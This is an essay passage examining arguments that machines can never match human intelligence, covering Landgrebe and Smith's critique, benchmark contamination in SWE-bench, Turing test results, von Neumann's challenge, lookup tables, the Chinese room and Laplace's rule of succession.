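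Landgrebe and Smith replied that Rapaport had invented a demand for perfect emulation. They said their actual claim is that nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. They have a point, since the word "perfect" doesn't appear in the steps above. But step 2 still requires an emulation of the brain, and Rapaport's objection to that step doesn't depend on how exact the emulation has to be.

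He had also asked what turbulence, one of their main examples of a complex system, has to do with thinking. They replied that blood flow in the brain is turbulent and that the brain's electrical activity has similar features. Neither fact shows that a machine has to reproduce turbulence to think. Engineers build working aeroplanes without being able to fully predict the air around a wing.

Step 3 has a similar problem. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people create intelligence without any mathematics when they have children, but they say engineering is different because an engineer must be able to predict what a machine will do. Training a neural network falls between the two. Engineers understand the training procedure, but they usually find out what the network can do by testing it afterwards, and they built chatbots without first having a mathematical model of conversation.

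The book argued that machines would not master conversation, because there are too many possible conversations to collect a representative sample. But a machine can handle cases it hasn't been shown, as a calculator does when it adds two new numbers. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and an LLM at the same time, then say which was the human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers had told the model to play a particular character. Passing for a person for five minutes isn't the same as holding a useful conversation for a week, but it is much more than one would expect from the book's argument.

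Machines can also surpass people at dealing with complex systems that they model only partially. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from about four decades of weather records, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of the measures compared. No person could come close without a computer. City traffic is another such system. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Nobody has provided such a proof for Waymo's cars, but in the company's own analysis they have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

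The authors accept that machines can beat people at particular tasks, as AlphaGo does at Go. They don't call AlphaGo intelligent, because it can't solve kinds of problem it hasn't met before. Their argument therefore doesn't identify any test on which machines will never beat people, and someone could accept all of it and still expect machines to win on every test in this report.

They come closer to naming a specific limit with what they call practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness and guides most of what people do. They say no suitable training data for it could ever exist. This argument has the same weakness as Denning's about tacit knowledge, because a machine can produce its own data by practising, as the table tennis robot Ace did.

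### The audit of a coding benchmark

If the theoretical argument fails, machines' test results matter more, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that these results are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 problems reported in open-source software. A model gets the report and the program's code and has to fix the problem. A fix counts if it passes the project's own automated tests. By early 2026, leading models scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 problems.

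In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected fixes that worked. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which strongly suggests that those solutions were in their training data, a problem known as contamination.

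Contamination raises a model's score, while tests that reject good fixes lower it. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible to pass without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%, and a higher score would be a reason to suspect contamination. The audit shows that we can't trust the scores, but it doesn't show that the models were worse at programming than their scores implied.

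Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to resist contamination. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out in 2025, against over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. They admit that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination can't explain the whole difference. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on the public part of the test, though this is the company's own figure and public tasks can leak into training data.

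Contamination affects other kinds of test too. Researchers have taken multiple-choice questions, hidden one of the wrong answers and asked models to fill it in. There are countless possible wrong answers, so a model that gives the hidden one exactly has probably seen the question before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination was reliable in all circumstances.

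Companies can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck alone makes their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

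Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. But they concede that it doesn't prove their own thesis. A flawed test can't show that a machine has an ability, lacks it or could never have it. They conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general machine intelligence without providing evidence that it's impossible, which seems right.

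### Their prediction about new tests

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines would fail a better test, one whose data are non-ergodic, kept out of training, continually renewed and resistant to optimisation. They expect this because they think a machine can't handle any sequence of tokens that its training data didn't contain.

Taken literally, the prediction is already false. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so hardly any can have been in a model's training data, yet an LLM can add most pairs by writing out the steps. The prediction is more interesting if it is about new kinds of situation.

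They say *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by researchers at Apple, already supports them. In one of its puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs and failed completely with more. But ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and few people could list them all without a mistake. The rules of the puzzle also never change, so it doesn't test whether a model can cope with a changing world. Critics soon noticed that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution.

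A fair test of the prediction would use tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained, taken from a part of life that keeps changing. People would do the same tasks with the same information. The prediction would have failed if machines matched people on one new set of tasks after another for several years, without extra training for each set.

The prediction may be impossible to disprove. Landgrebe and Smith are also confident that any test of this kind of reliability will become a target for developers. If so, they could dismiss any test that machines pass by saying that developers had optimised for it. They would need to say in advance which tests count.

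Some existing tests already meet part of the standard, because their tasks are new each time:

| Test | Best machine result | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 35 of 42 points | About a tenth of contestants scored 35 or more |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest finals, September 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 for the best team |
| ForecastBench, October 2025 | Error score of 0.101 | 0.081 for expert forecasters |

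The two contests count against a broad version of the prediction. Their organisers write new problems every year and keep them secret until the contest, so the models can't have memorised the answers. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 also counts against it, though less clearly, because the models may have practised on similar games. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that contest problems, though new, are not open-ended, because they have fixed rules and definite answers.

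ForecastBench is closer to what they have in mind, because it asks for the probability of future events in complex systems such as economies and governments. A question might ask whether a price will rise by a certain date. Nobody can leak the answers, since the events haven't happened yet. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, adjusted for how hard the questions were. Before that adjustment, a forecast of 80% for an event that happens has an error of (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25 per question.

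Expert forecasters were still ahead of the best models in October 2025, but those models had already passed ordinary members of the public. The organisers calculated that if the trend continued, models would catch up with the experts around the end of 2026. The trend is weak evidence that models will eventually surpass the experts, since progress could stall just short of their level. But the models had already learned enough from past data to forecast new events better than most people. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can't cope with anything absent from their training.

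## Why a permanent limit is hard to state

Landgrebe and Smith don't say which tests would prove them wrong, and most claims of a permanent limit also leave something important unspecified. Here are the nine claims, with the results as of late 2026.

| Machines will never... | Measure | Human baseline | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beat people at chess or Go | Games won | World champions | Early programs were weak and could only count out moves | Failed in 1997 (chess) and 2017 (Go) |
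| have common sense about language | Winograd schemas | Fluent adults (92–94%) | Nobody can write down what everyone knows | Failed on this test by 2022 |
| match skills of the hand and body | Crashes, matches, chores | Drivers, professional players, ordinary adults | Skill needs a body and know-how that nobody can state | Failed for driving in prepared areas, open for housework |
| solve unfamiliar puzzles as well as people | ARC-AGI-3 | Middle finisher on each level | Machines did badly on each new test | Best score 81% or 100%, depending on the harness |
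| be creative | Word lists, blind judging of writing | Average adults, the top tenth, trained writers | Machines do only what people tell them | Ahead of the average person, behind the top tenth |
| learn from as little data and energy as people | Words, hours of practice, watt-hours | Children, game testers, a 20-watt brain | Machines have usually needed far more | People lead on words, energy depends on the task |
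| see every mathematical truth that people can see | None for Gödel sentences | An idealised mathematician | Gödel's theorem | Most experts reject the argument |
| learn human-like behaviour in a practical amount of time | Margin over chance | People in the same situations | Complexity theory | The proof uses no facts about human behaviour |
| match general human intelligence | None fixed in advance | People in everyday life | Nobody can model a complex system | Unproved |

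The claims based on Gödel's theorem, complexity theory and complex systems are the most ambitious, and none includes a test that people will always win. The other six claims have tests, but their meaning still depends on which machines and people may take part and what they may use.

### Von Neumann's challenge

The best-known reply to claims that machines have a permanent limit comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer. At a talk he gave in Princeton in 1948, someone in the audience said that a mere machine can't really think. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who was there, reports in *Probability Theory* (2003) that von Neumann answered that if the questioner would tell him "precisely what it is that a machine cannot do", he could always make a machine that did it.

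This is one listener's recollection, in a book published 55 years after the talk, so the wording may not be exact. But von Neumann certainly held a similar view, because he gave a more careful version of it that September in a lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*.

The lecture relies on a 1943 result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised nerve cells. In von Neumann's version, each cell has a threshold of 1 or 2. A cell fires if at least that many of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs is. Suppose we want a network that fires when exactly one of two switches is on. Three cells with a threshold of 1 are enough:

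1. The first switch excites cell A and the second inhibits it, so A fires only if the first switch is on and the second is off.
2. Cell B has the opposite connections, so it fires only if the second switch is on and the first is off.
3. A and B both excite cell C, so C fires if either of them does.

The same method works for any rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of a finite number of switches. We build a group of cells to recognise each combination that gives a yes, then connect all the groups to cells that fire if any group does. (If the answer is yes when every switch is off, the network also needs a cell that always fires.) Jaynes gives the equivalent proof in logic. Five switches have 32 combinations, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rules, and for each rule there is a network that follows it.

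A finite network can carry out any rule with a finite number of possible inputs. Von Neumann concluded more broadly that such a network can do anything that people can describe completely and unambiguously in words. That is slightly too strong, because Turing had shown in 1936 that no machine can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, although the task is clearly described.

Von Neumann also had two reservations that the famous challenge omits, that the network might be too large to build and that people might not be able to describe the behaviour. He illustrated the second with recognising triangles. We can describe triangles with straight sides, then add ones with curved sides, ones with gaps, and ones that are only patches of shading. The list gets longer and vaguer, and recognising triangles is only a tiny part of our ability to see that two things look alike. He thought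 the simplest complete description of this ability might be a wiring diagram of the part of the brain that does it.

So someone who can't say precisely what machines can't do may still be right that a limit exists. This argument is weaker for measurable abilities, because engineers no longer need a full description of an ability. They can train a network from examples and a score. A modern von Neumann would probably ask how to score the ability, and anyone who claims a measurable limit should have an answer. But a scoring rule doesn't guarantee that a machine will succeed. We can easily check the factors of a 1,000-digit number by multiplying them, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them.

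### How big is a lookup table?

The general method for building these networks amounts to making a lookup table, which stores an answer to every possible question. If a test has a finite number of possible questions and each has a right answer, some table answers them all correctly. So, strictly speaking, a machine that could pass such a test is always possible.

For a short quiz, the table is small. Suppose the quiz has ten questions, each asking for the product of two two-digit numbers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so 90 × 90, or 8,100, questions are possible. No answer has more than four digits, so the whole table takes about 32 kilobytes, and it works whichever ten questions the examiner picks.

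A conversation is different because a good reply depends on everything said so far. The table needs a separate entry for each possible sequence of words the other person might have typed up to that point. Suppose that person types 40 words a minute half the time, and that only ten words (a low guess) could sensibly come next at each point.

| Test | Words the other person types | Entries needed |
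|---|---|---|
| Multiplication quiz | – | 8,100 |
| One-minute conversation | 20 | 10²⁰ |
| Five-minute conversation | 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| One-hour conversation | 1,200 | 10¹²⁰⁰ |

The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one entry, we would run out after four minutes of conversation.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His machine could pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up replies that intelligent people had written in advance, but he argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber objects that no memorising machine could pass a Turing test (*In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, 2015). *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) also calculates that a table covering even modest conversations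 would need more space than the observable universe, and infers that the brain can't work by looking up stored replies either.

Block's example shows that giving the right answers isn't the same as being intelligent. But nobody could build the table the example relies on, so a machine that holds a good conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson stresses how fast the table grows. In our example, every extra word makes it ten times as large. An LLM also needs more computation for a longer conversation, but doubling the number of words typically requires at most about four times as much.

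Von Neumann had made a similar point in his 1948 lecture, in a passage quoted in *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic in computer science*. Logicians ask only whether some finite number of steps is enough, even if they would take longer than the universe lasts, but engineers need the answer by a certain time, and every step has a small chance of going wrong. He estimated that a typical problem might take 10¹² operations, so the chance of an error in each operation would have to be far below one in 10¹².

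The lookup table therefore proves only that a machine exists mathematically, not that anyone could build it. Someone defending a permanent limit can restrict the claim to machines of practical size and speed. But what is practical changes with technology, so they have to give figures, such as 100 million words and 20 watts for learning a language. They also have to account for the brain being a physical object of practical size, which is where the simulation argument starts.

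In *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) prove that no finite number of questions can establish what a machine in a sealed box computes. Suppose an examiner accepts a machine after 1,000 right answers. The examiner would also accept a second machine that gave the same 1,000 answers, even if it would get some other question wrong. They conclude that we should stop asking whether machines match human intelligence and instead ask how useful machines are at particular tasks.

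The proof is correct, but it applies equally to a child who has just done 1,000 sums correctly. Teachers still reasonably conclude that the child can add. If a box gave wrong answers to 1% of all questions, its chance of getting 1,000 randomly chosen ones right would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. We ask only that people's mistakes be rare, and a test can show that for a machine too, even though it can't show that the machine will never make one.

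### Every machine fails at something

Some arguments for a limit show that every machine fails at some task, and then conclude that some task defeats every machine. This doesn't follow. Here are three imaginary machines:

| | Sudoku | Chess | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Machine B | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Machine C | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Each machine in the table fails at least one task, so every row contains a failure. A permanent limit would require a task that all the machines fail, and the table has no column made up entirely of failures.

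We could combine the three machines into one that passes everything, but the same mistake is possible when there is no best machine. In an endless series of machines, the first could count to 1, the second to 2, and so on. Every machine would fail at some number, but for any number, the series would include a machine that can count to it.

Lucas's argument has this form, because each machine has its own Gödel sentence, just as Lucas has his own in Whiteley's example. The successive ARC tests can mislead us in the same way, because making a new test for each generation of machines doesn't give us a single test that every generation fails.

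The halting problem is the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this for all programs, but any single question is answered correctly either by a program that always answers "it stops" or by one that always answers "it runs forever". The limit therefore applies only to the infinite collection of questions, which no test can include in full. There is also no sign that people could answer them all.

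The claim that people will always lead in some ability is false if, for each ability, some machine beats them. It can be a different machine each time, so it doesn't matter that Sony's table tennis robot and the Go program KataGo can't play each other's games. Artificial general intelligence is a stricter standard because one system has to be good at nearly everything.

### When people may use machines

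Most human achievements depend on tools. A mathematician without pencil and paper would do much worse, and writing itself is an invention. If the human baseline includes tools, it rises whenever the tools improve.

If the rules let people use any existing machine, even the one they are competing against, they can copy its answers and do no worse than draw, as correspondence chess players can. The claim that machines will never surpass humans is then true, but we learn nothing from it about human ability.

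The problem is more serious for groups with plenty of time. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with large organisations of humans. An organisation with no limit on its tools or time could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, so the comparison only makes sense if the organisation is limited to tools that existed at a stated date.

Unaided people can also get better by learning from machines. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that their decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. But using machines may also weaken people's skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Before the change, doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations.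 Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the examinations they did without it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall. If people lose skills this way, though, a machine could surpass them without improving.

Anyone making a claim about "humans" should therefore specify which people, when, and with what equipment. For example, the best score an unaided person achieved before 2025 will never change.

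### Passing for human

In 1637 René Descartes made an unusually clear claim about what machines could never do. He wrote that no machine could arrange words into a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that he would probably have accepted the Turing test as a good test of his view that machines can't think.

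Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a machine would pass for the human at least 30% of the time after an average questioner had five minutes to question it. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time when instructed to play a particular character and 36% of the time without that instruction. Even the lower rate would still have met Turing's prediction, about 25 years late. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed 23% of the time.

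Judges would choose a perfect imitation of a person half the time, because they could only guess. Jones and Bergen's judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so it wasn't a perfect copy of the people in the experiment. If the judges had all reversed their answers, they would have caught it 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 seems to have matched the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did, but it can't have surpassed them at being human.

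Any measure of likeness to people has a ceiling, because a machine can't be more human than people are. In the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that a human had about a one in 10,000 chance of playing, according to its own network. A test of likeness would count that move as an error, even though AlphaGo won the game.

Tests with answers set by a group of people have a ceiling too. If the right answer is whatever most of the group chose, a machine can agree with the group more often than an individual does, but it can't score higher than the group.

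Turing saw that his game was weighted against the machine. He wrote that a person pretending to be a machine would do badly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give them away. A machine might likewise think in its own way and still fail to pass for a person. Turing accepted this because he was interested in what passing the test would show, rather than what failing it would show.

The result also depends on the judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that an LLM passed in Finnish in Finland, although models have far less Finnish text to learn from than English. It mentions another test, with rock climbers, in which an LLM got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about the physical experience. Someone defending a permanent limit could always propose stricter judges, such as experienced climbers or a person's spouse of thirty years. Many people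 would fail those tests too, so at some point the tests stop measuring intelligence.

### The Chinese room

Even if a machine passes every test, a critic can still say that it doesn't understand anything. The best-known argument for this view is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he passes back answers by following rules based only on the shapes of the characters. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same rules as a program wouldn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

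The most common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and notes. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. His critics can reply that his head would then contain a second system, which understands things he doesn't.

It's hard to judge this by imagining Searle's Chinese room, because the room would be absurdly slow. An LLM with 70 billion parameters does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. At one operation per second, Searle would need over 4,000 years to produce one.

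We don't need to decide who is right to assess a claim about measurable abilities. Searle assumes from the start that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument can't imply a lower score on any test. Nor does it apply to all machines, since Searle thought that the brain is a machine and that another machine with the same causal powers could think. He denied only that running a program is enough for thinking.

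People sometimes mean something more ordinary when they say a machine doesn't understand. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. Turing proposed an oral examination to test for understanding. In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan.

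Examiners ask such questions to find out whether a student understands an answer or has just memorized it. A machine can fail them, as several language models did when researchers reworded the WinoGrande sentences. This kind of understanding is measurable, so a claim about it can turn out to be wrong. The examination can't be used to determine whether the machine feels anything when it writes a sonnet.

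### Does success ever count?

People have complained since at least 1950 that critics discount whatever machines achieve. Turing noticed that year that explaining how a machine could do something didn't impress critics, because they thought any mechanical method must be "rather base". Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

Under that definition, machines can never have intelligence. But the abilities it covers change every year, so this limit doesn't apply to any particular ability.

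Sceptics answer that the early tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. Chess seemed a reasonable sign of it because people who play excellent chess can usually do many other difficult things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superbly and do nothing else, so it was sensible to look for a better test.

It can be fair to change a test after it has been passed, as happened with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been watching for small movements that people made when it reached the right number. Pfungst's change was fair because the new test measured arithmetic better and any schoolchild would have passed it.

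This answer defends the critics' broader view of intelligence, but it doesn't make the original claim true. Unlike Hans, who couldn't do arithmetic, Deep Blue did win at chess. Someone who said that no machine would ever beat the world champion was wrong, even if chess turned out to reveal little about general intelligence. Sceptics would be more convincing if they admitted such failures and said in advance what would count against their next claim. The same goes for optimists, who have sometimes treated one high score as proof of general intelligence.

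### What a list of failures proves

Sceptics were wrong about chess, Go, language and driving, and many people conclude that they will be wrong about everything else. This argument has a serious bias, but it also has some force, particularly against anyone whose only reasoning is that machines can't do something yet.

The track record of claims that machines will "never" do something can be misleading for two reasons. People remember the claims that failed, and a claim of "never" can be refuted on any day but can't be confirmed by any particular date. Suppose people make 20 such claims, of which 15 are false and 5 are true, and after fifty years machines have refuted 12 of them. Every claim settled so far has failed, which would also be the case if all 20 were false. The eight open claims include the five true ones, but nobody can tell which they are.

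In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport argues that only a mathematical proof could show that some part of thinking isn't computable, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think that AI won't eventually match human intelligence. That seems right, but the absence of a proof isn't evidence that machines will match it. An ability could be computable and still take too much time or energy for any machine that people will build.

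Even without the bias, a list of failures supports "the next claim will probably fail" much better than "all of them will". A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how large the difference can be. If *n* out of *n* claims have failed and we know nothing else about them, the probability that the next *k* will all fail is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1)

Claims of a permanent limit have failed for chess, Go, the Winograd schemas, driving and the first ARC puzzles. By Laplace's rule of succession, after five failures, the probability that the next claim fails is 6/7, or 86%. But the CHC model has over 80 narrow abilities, and the probability that 80 more claims all fail is 6/86, or about 7%.

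We shouldn't take the 7% too seriously. Laplace's formula treats every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start, which makes it very hard for any number of examples to support a rule with no exceptions. Someone could reasonably be much more confident if they had another reason to expect such a rule, for instance that the brain is a physical system and engineers can build physical systems. But most of their confidence would then come from that reason rather than from the list.

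Turing doubted that past examples of human works and customs were a good basis for generalising. He was criticising people who claimed that machines have limits, but his warning applies equally to people who generalise from a few such claims that failed.

A fairer sample would be claims that someone collected before knowing how they would turn out. Turing's 1950 list of sixteen things that machines supposedly can't do comes close, though he probably chose them partly to make the critics look silly. At least three of the claims have failed, since machines now make mistakes and use words properly by most standards, and some people say they have fallen in love with a chatbot. New mathematical proofs count against a fourth, that machines can't do anything really new. Whether machines can learn from experience is still partly open. Most of the other claims, such as that machines can't be kind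 or fall in love, can't be settled yet because there is no agreed measure.
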